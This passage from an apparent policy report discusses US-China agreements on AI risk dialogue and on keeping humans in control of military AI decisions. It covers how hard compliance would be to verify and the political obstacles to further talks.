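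In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw a similar lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

The second agreement came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation begins. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The official Chinese account quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control, which is broader and vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military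 AI*, writes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

A pledge to keep humans involved in launch decisions would be difficult to monitor, because a missile launch looks the same from outside whether an officer or a computer ordered it. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who approves 100 machine recommendations an hour would count as involved despite having only 36 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, he expects commanders under pressure to rely on what the machine recommends.

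Neither government has reported any inspection under either agreement. Chris McGuire suggested that the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. AsiaOne reported that Bessent praised the Shenzhen understanding and, in the same interview, called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing could reasonably interpret that remark as a promise to stay ahead.

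American politics may be an obstacle too. Guo Shan, a partner at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that serious talks on AI safety have probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because Chinese officials see infighting in the administration and don't know whom to talk to.
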